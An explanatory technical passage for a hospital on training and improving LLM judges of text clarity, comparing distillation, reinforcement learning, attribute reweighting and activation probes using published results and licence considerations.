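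Anthropic's clause has no exception for classifiers. Customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, written for schools, use the same wording. The commercial version took effect on 17 June 2025 and gives customers ownership of the output, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, but the restriction still applies to output they own.

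Whether these terms allow a judge trained on Claude's rankings depends on what counts as "competing". An internal tool that checks the clarity of medicine explanations competes with Claude much less than a general-purpose judge that others can download or buy. Wang and Deng released a general-purpose judge trained on Claude's verdicts, but that doesn't show that Anthropic approved. The hospital should check the version of the terms it has agreed to and, if it plans to share its judge, ask Anthropic for written permission.

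It can also avoid the question by using an open-weight teacher whose licence permits training on its output. Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, the two best open judges on RankJudge, are possible choices if their licences allow it.

Some judges are trained without a teacher model. Self-Taught Evaluator created pairs in which one answer was meant to be worse, had the model judge them, and trained it on the judgements that picked the intended winner. It then repeated the process with the improved model. Its 70-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for RISE-Judge and 86.7 for GPT-4o.

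## Improving an open judge by reinforcement learning, reweighting or reading its internal states

A distilled judge learns to copy its teacher, including the teacher's consistent mistakes. The hospital can improve an open judge in three other ways, all of which can use labels from patients. It can reward the judge during training for each correct verdict, change how much each quality counts towards the verdict, or fit a small classifier to the judge's activations.

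### Rewarding the right verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge practises on labelled pairs and learns from its own successes and failures:

1. Collect pairs of completions with a label for the better one.
2. Have the judge write several judgements of each pair, each with its reasoning and a verdict.
3. Give each judgement a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.
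4. Adjust the judge's parameters so that judgements with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each judgement only with the others of the same pair:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight judgements are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgement then has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training discourages each of the rarer wrong judgements more strongly than it reinforces each right one.

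This method neither needs nor can use examples of good reasoning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train judges and points out that it ignores any written reasons for a preference. If a patient chooses one text and explains that the word "contraindicated" made the other unclear, only the choice affects the reward. A judge that makes the right choice for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

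### JudgeLRM and J1

In an early example, *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the 100,000 pairs that Zhu and colleagues had collected for JudgeLM. GPT-4 had scored these pairs, so the labels still came from a teacher. Each judge reasoned and then scored both answers from 1 to 10. It gained 2 points of reward for putting them in the same order as GPT-4 and lost 1.5 otherwise. It also earned smaller rewards for correct formatting, for matching GPT-4's exact scores, and for separating the answers by at least as much as GPT-4 did.

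The table compares the results with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. PandaLM's labels come from people.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test | Agreement with people on PandaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
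| Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Judges trained by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning matched GPT-4's judgments about equally well, but those trained by reinforcement learning matched human judgments better. This may be partly because JudgeLM's data put the scores before the reasons, so the fine-tuned judges probably did the same.

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning outperformed fine-tuning most on topics where many questions needed reasoning to judge. Their fitted line predicts no gain for topics where no questions need reasoning. The line is based on only five topics, but it suggests that the hospital should expect less improvement in judging clarity than in judging calculations.

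In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided both human labels and a teacher's verdicts by deliberately making one answer in each pair worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. For 17,000 prompts from ordinary chats, a model altered each prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse one for the original.

The table gives the judges' percentage accuracy on PPE, a benchmark with one part based on people's choices in Chatbot Arena and another on answers that a program can check. The 70-billion-parameter DPO judge comes from earlier work and was trained on the same pairs.

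| Judge | People's choices | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DPO | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 72.9 |

The larger judge became much better at recognising correct answers, but its 0.4-point gain in matching people's choices is within the margin of error. There may have been little left to gain, since the far larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%.

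Such a judge can learn about relevance from the chat pairs, because an answer to an altered prompt is slightly off the subject. That answer may still be perfectly clear, so the judge learns little about clarity from them.

Training did not remove position bias. Reversing the order of the two responses changed the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdict on 36.8% of the pairs with checkable answers. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered this share to 28.7%.

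Whitehouse and colleagues got better results from a judge that scored one answer at a time. They trained it on the same pairs, rewarding it whenever it gave the better answer the higher score. It scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the best pairwise judge of that size was right whichever answer came first on 43.9%. The hospital could therefore train a scoring judge from patients' choices alone. But this training doesn't fix what a score of 7 means, so the hospital would need patient ratings to set a cut-off.

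### Training with and without a teacher

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge, which can write and run short programs while it judges. One prompt asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, in which O appeared at least 40 times. TIR-Judge ran a program that counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and found that the second contained lower-case letters. The untrained Qwen3 8B tried to count without a program, got 23 and 20, and chose the wrong answer.

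The training set had about 26,000 examples. The labels for chat and safety came from existing preference collections, and many of those for reasoning and instruction-following came from answer keys and programs. A correct verdict with faulty code or formatting earned a tenth of the full reward. On chat and safety prompts, the judge had to answer without running code to earn the full reward.

One version of TIR-Judge first imitated about 10,000 judgements by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other had no teacher. It began with reinforcement learning, then imitated its own best correct judgements and returned to reinforcement learning. These are percentage accuracies on pairs:

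| Test | 8B untrained | 8B with teacher | 8B without | 4B untrained | 4B with teacher | 4B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 65.5 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 60.4 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 61.3 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 62.2 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 73.7 |
| RewardBench | 87.0 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 86.7 |

Xu and colleagues' results support their conclusion that a judge can improve without a teacher. They do not show that a teacher is useless, because the judge trained without one had up to three rounds of reinforcement learning, while the paper describes only one round for the judge trained with a teacher. The gains on RewardBench, which includes ordinary chat, were small. A judge trained on the same data but unable to run code did slightly better on chat and safety than one that could, so running code probably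 adds little when judging clarity.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the opposite result about teachers. A Qwen3 8B judge that first imitated the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B had an alpha of 0.89 with that teacher's scores, compared with 0.86 for one trained by reinforcement learning alone. For a 4B judge, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. But these figures measure agreement with the teacher's scores, and seeing the teacher's reasoning naturally helps a judge reproduce them.

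In the same experiments, 100 steps of reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on 32 A100 GPUs. The best judges needed 100 to 200 steps, or 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours. For judges that had already learned to imitate the teacher, reinforcement learning mainly reduced the share of badly formatted answers, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

### Why labels for clarity are harder to get

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a developer can produce thousands of answers labeled right or wrong without asking anyone. No program can check clarity this way, so the labels have to come from patients, from a teacher model or from clear texts that the hospital damages on purpose. Patients are slow and disagree with each other, a teacher model passes on its biases, and the deliberate damage may not resemble the faults of real chatbots.

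Disagreement also reduces how much the reward rises when the judge improves. With perfect labels, a judge that improves from 70% to 80% accuracy raises its average reward by 0.10. If 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's own errors, its average reward rises by only 0.06, from 0.62 to 0.68, so the hospital needs more pairs to get the same improvement.

### Reweighting a judge's answers

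Reweighting leaves the judge unchanged and needs far fewer labels. Cao and colleagues' work on 21 judges suggests why it could work: judges that chose different winners often agreed about the separate qualities of the texts. The hospital can therefore ask about those qualities and learn from patients how much each should count:

1. Choose several attributes and ask the judge which text in each pair has more of each, in both orders.
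2. Record 1 if it picks text A both times, −1 if it picks B both times and 0 if its answer changes.
3. Collect patients' choices for a few hundred of the pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to find the weights that make the patients' choices most probable.
5. Apply the weights to new pairs.

With three attributes, the formula that described a judge's own choices becomes

P(patients prefer A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

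Each d is again one of the recorded answers and each w its weight. Suppose the judge rates A's wording as plainer, and B as more logically ordered and more detailed. If the patients' choices give weights of 1.5 for wording, 0.8 for order and 0.4 for detail, and b is 0, the total is 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.3. The formula gives A a 57% chance of being preferred. A judge that gave the same ratings but weighted detail at 1 and the other two at 0.5 each would have a total of −1 and choose B.

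### What the average gain hides

Cao and colleagues tested reweighting with 87 attributes. They fitted separate weights for each judge on each of 17 datasets, using three quarters of the pairs, and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and each of the 21 judges improved on average.

Nearly a third of that gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench, where agreement rose from 65.0% to 94.4%. The researchers used only pairs in which a plain answer was right and an elaborate, formatted one was wrong, so the longer answer was right only 3.8% of the time. A formula could do well on these pairs by choosing the plainer text. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points.

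The next-largest gain, 16.5 points on MT-Bench, is also doubtful. Agreement with people started at 62%, although judges usually match people on more than 80% of MT-Bench pairs when neither calls a tie. Perhaps the judges' ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors, whereas the formula nearly always produces a winner. On the nine datasets with human labels, the average gain was 4.7 points, or 3.2 without MT-Bench.

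Reweighting often made judges worse at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, agreement fell for 12 of the 21 judges and by 2.4 points on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5%. The 87 weights were fitted to only 463 pairs, so some of them probably reflected chance. The formula also leaves out the judge's overall verdict, which was already very accurate for Kimi K3. Adding that verdict to the formula might prevent such losses, but the researchers did not test this.

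### Reweighting or fine-tuning

For four judges, the researchers compared reweighting with supervised fine-tuning using LoRA. "All labels" means a median of 2,131 per dataset. The figures are average agreement in per cent:

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuning, all labels | Reweighting, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
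| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

Reweighting was better than fine-tuning for all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning was better for the three Qwen models with all the labels. This makes sense because fine-tuning can change which features of a text affect the judge's answers, while reweighting can only combine the answers it already gives. If those answers don't reflect which wording patients find plain, reweighting can't correct them.

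Reweighting also needs enough labels to help. With 32 labels per dataset, it made two of the four judges slightly worse. In a separate test with nine judges on three datasets, the gains levelled off at 128 to 256 labels.

Reweighting takes little compute to fit but many model calls to use. Asking about 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls for each pair. Six attributes take 12, so comparing all 120 pairs of the hospital's 16 explanations would take 1,440 calls, compared with 240 for a single question. Six attributes gave most of the gain, with Qwen3.5 27B reaching 73.3%, compared with 74.3% for all 87. But the researchers chose those six by first fitting all 87 to the full training set. A hospital with 250 labels would do better to choose a few attributes based on what patients say about unclear texts.

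Listing the same six attributes in a rubric worked less well for three of the judges and about equally well for the fourth. A rubric specifies which qualities the judge should consider but leaves their weighting to the judge.

### Reading the judge's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts human ratings from a judge's activations, so it needs an open-weight model. The hospital would run the judge on each text, save the activations from one layer just before the judge gives its score, and fit the classifier to patients' ratings without changing the judge.

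Haldar and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 on the SummEval news summaries. A tool called a sparse autoencoder first translated the activations into features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers kept those that were active unusually often for summaries the experts had rated highly, or for summaries they had rated poorly. For coherence, this left 74 features for Gemma and 57 for Qwen. They trained the probes on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table gives alphas with the experts' median rating:

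| Criterion | Gemma 3, its own score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, its own score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probe did worse than the judge's own score only for Gemma on consistency. The improvements on relevance are small enough to be chance.

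Because the probes had learned the experts' scale in training, the researchers also fitted a classifier to the judge's probabilities for each score. On fluency, this classifier alone raised Gemma from −0.42 to 0.38, so most of the improvement came from learning the scale. On coherence, it reached only 0.51 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, well below the probes' 0.68. The activations therefore seem to contain information about coherence that the judge's output lacks.

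The sparse autoencoder contributed little. A probe on the raw activations also reached 0.68 on coherence for both judges, so the hospital could skip that step.

### Recognising the writer instead of the quality

The researchers divided the summaries at random, without keeping those from the same program or about the same article together. On average, each of the 16 programs had 80 summaries in the training set and 20 in the test set, and each of the 100 articles had about 13 in the training set and 3 in the test set. A probe could learn to recognise a program's style and predict the rating its summaries usually got without detecting coherence, and it would then fail on a new program.

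Haldar and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Differences between articles explain almost none of the variation in expert ratings, and differences between programs explain at most 31%. A classifier given only 13 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached an alpha of just 0.14 on coherence.

They also argue that a probe that recognised which program wrote a summary would predict all four criteria equally well, so features chosen for one criterion would have no advantage. This argument is weaker, because a program can write coherent summaries that miss the main point, so a probe could learn each program's average score on each criterion. The better test is to train on some programs and articles and test on others. The hospital should likewise keep every explanation from at least one chatbot, and every answer to some questions,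 for testing only.

### When a probe is worth fitting

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested probes on 50 open judges and eight sets of labelled pairs. The table shows six of the sets. The second column shows the accuracy of the judges' own verdicts after averaging over both orders of the answers, and the last shows how well a classifier did when it saw only their lengths.

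| Dataset | Judges' verdicts | Probe | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 45.6% | 84.6% | 80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% | 96% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% | 52% |
| HH-RLHF, human choices between chat answers | 58.2% | 55.5% | 49% |

Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on LLMBar, which makes the probe's large gain there less impressive. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%. The activations therefore did contain useful information beyond length, though much less than the uncorrected score implies.

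Across the eight datasets, probes gained most where length alone predicted the labels well. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest 75% accuracy from length alone as a rough threshold for using a probe. The hospital can easily check this, but if length alone predicts the labels well, the probe may also be learning length. On Chatbot Arena, the closest of the eight to everyday preferences, the probe added only 1.5 points.

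They also found no benefit when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric in Indian languages. This conflicts with the SummEval results, but each of the two datasets had only 80 human-scored answers, which may be too few to fit a useful probe. Haldar and colleagues had 1,280 training summaries.

Probes did better than fine-tuning in one comparison and worse in another. With 3,349 labels, a probe raised the accuracy of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small from 70.0% to 75.3%, while fine-tuning all its parameters lowered it to 65.9%. The researchers did not adjust the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might have avoided the loss. In the other comparison, LoRA fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while a probe with the same labels reached only 63.4%.

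Access to a judge's activations also lets researchers correct its biases directly. Switching off a few of the components that carried position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%. Removing the part of the activations that represented length eliminated the measured preference for longer texts but left agreement with people unchanged, so reducing a judge's bias does not necessarily make it more accurate.

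### Which method to try first

The figures in this table come from the studies above and the work on distillation, so they show what researchers used, which may be more than each method needs.

| Method | Labels | Computing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A teacher's verdicts on about 250 pairs for a narrow task, or tens of thousands for a general judge | Under an hour on one graphics processor for a narrow task | Copying the teacher's consistent mistakes |
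| Reinforcement learning | 22,000 to 100,000 labelled pairs | As much as 1,280 processor-hours | A large bill for little gain on questions of taste |
| Reweighting | 128 to 256 labels | Almost none to fit, but 12 calls per pair with six attributes | Replacing a good overall verdict with a worse formula |
| Probe | About 1,300 expert ratings for scores, or a few hundred to a few thousand labelled pairs | Almost none to fit, and one pass through the judge per prompt | Learning length or a writer's style instead of quality |

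If the hospital can collect about 250 patient choices for training, it should try reweighting first. It can also fit a probe to the same choices with almost no extra work, and keep whichever method does better on new questions and a new chatbot. Distillation makes more sense if a large model agrees well with patients and the hospital needs to judge many texts cheaply. Reinforcement learning is hard to justify for clarity alone unless the hospital already has tens of thousands of reliable labels.

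To tell whether the change helped, the hospital will need more than the 200 explanations it used to check its first judge. If the old and new judges differ on 20% of pairs, the hospital will need about 480 test pairs to distinguish a 4-point improvement from chance.
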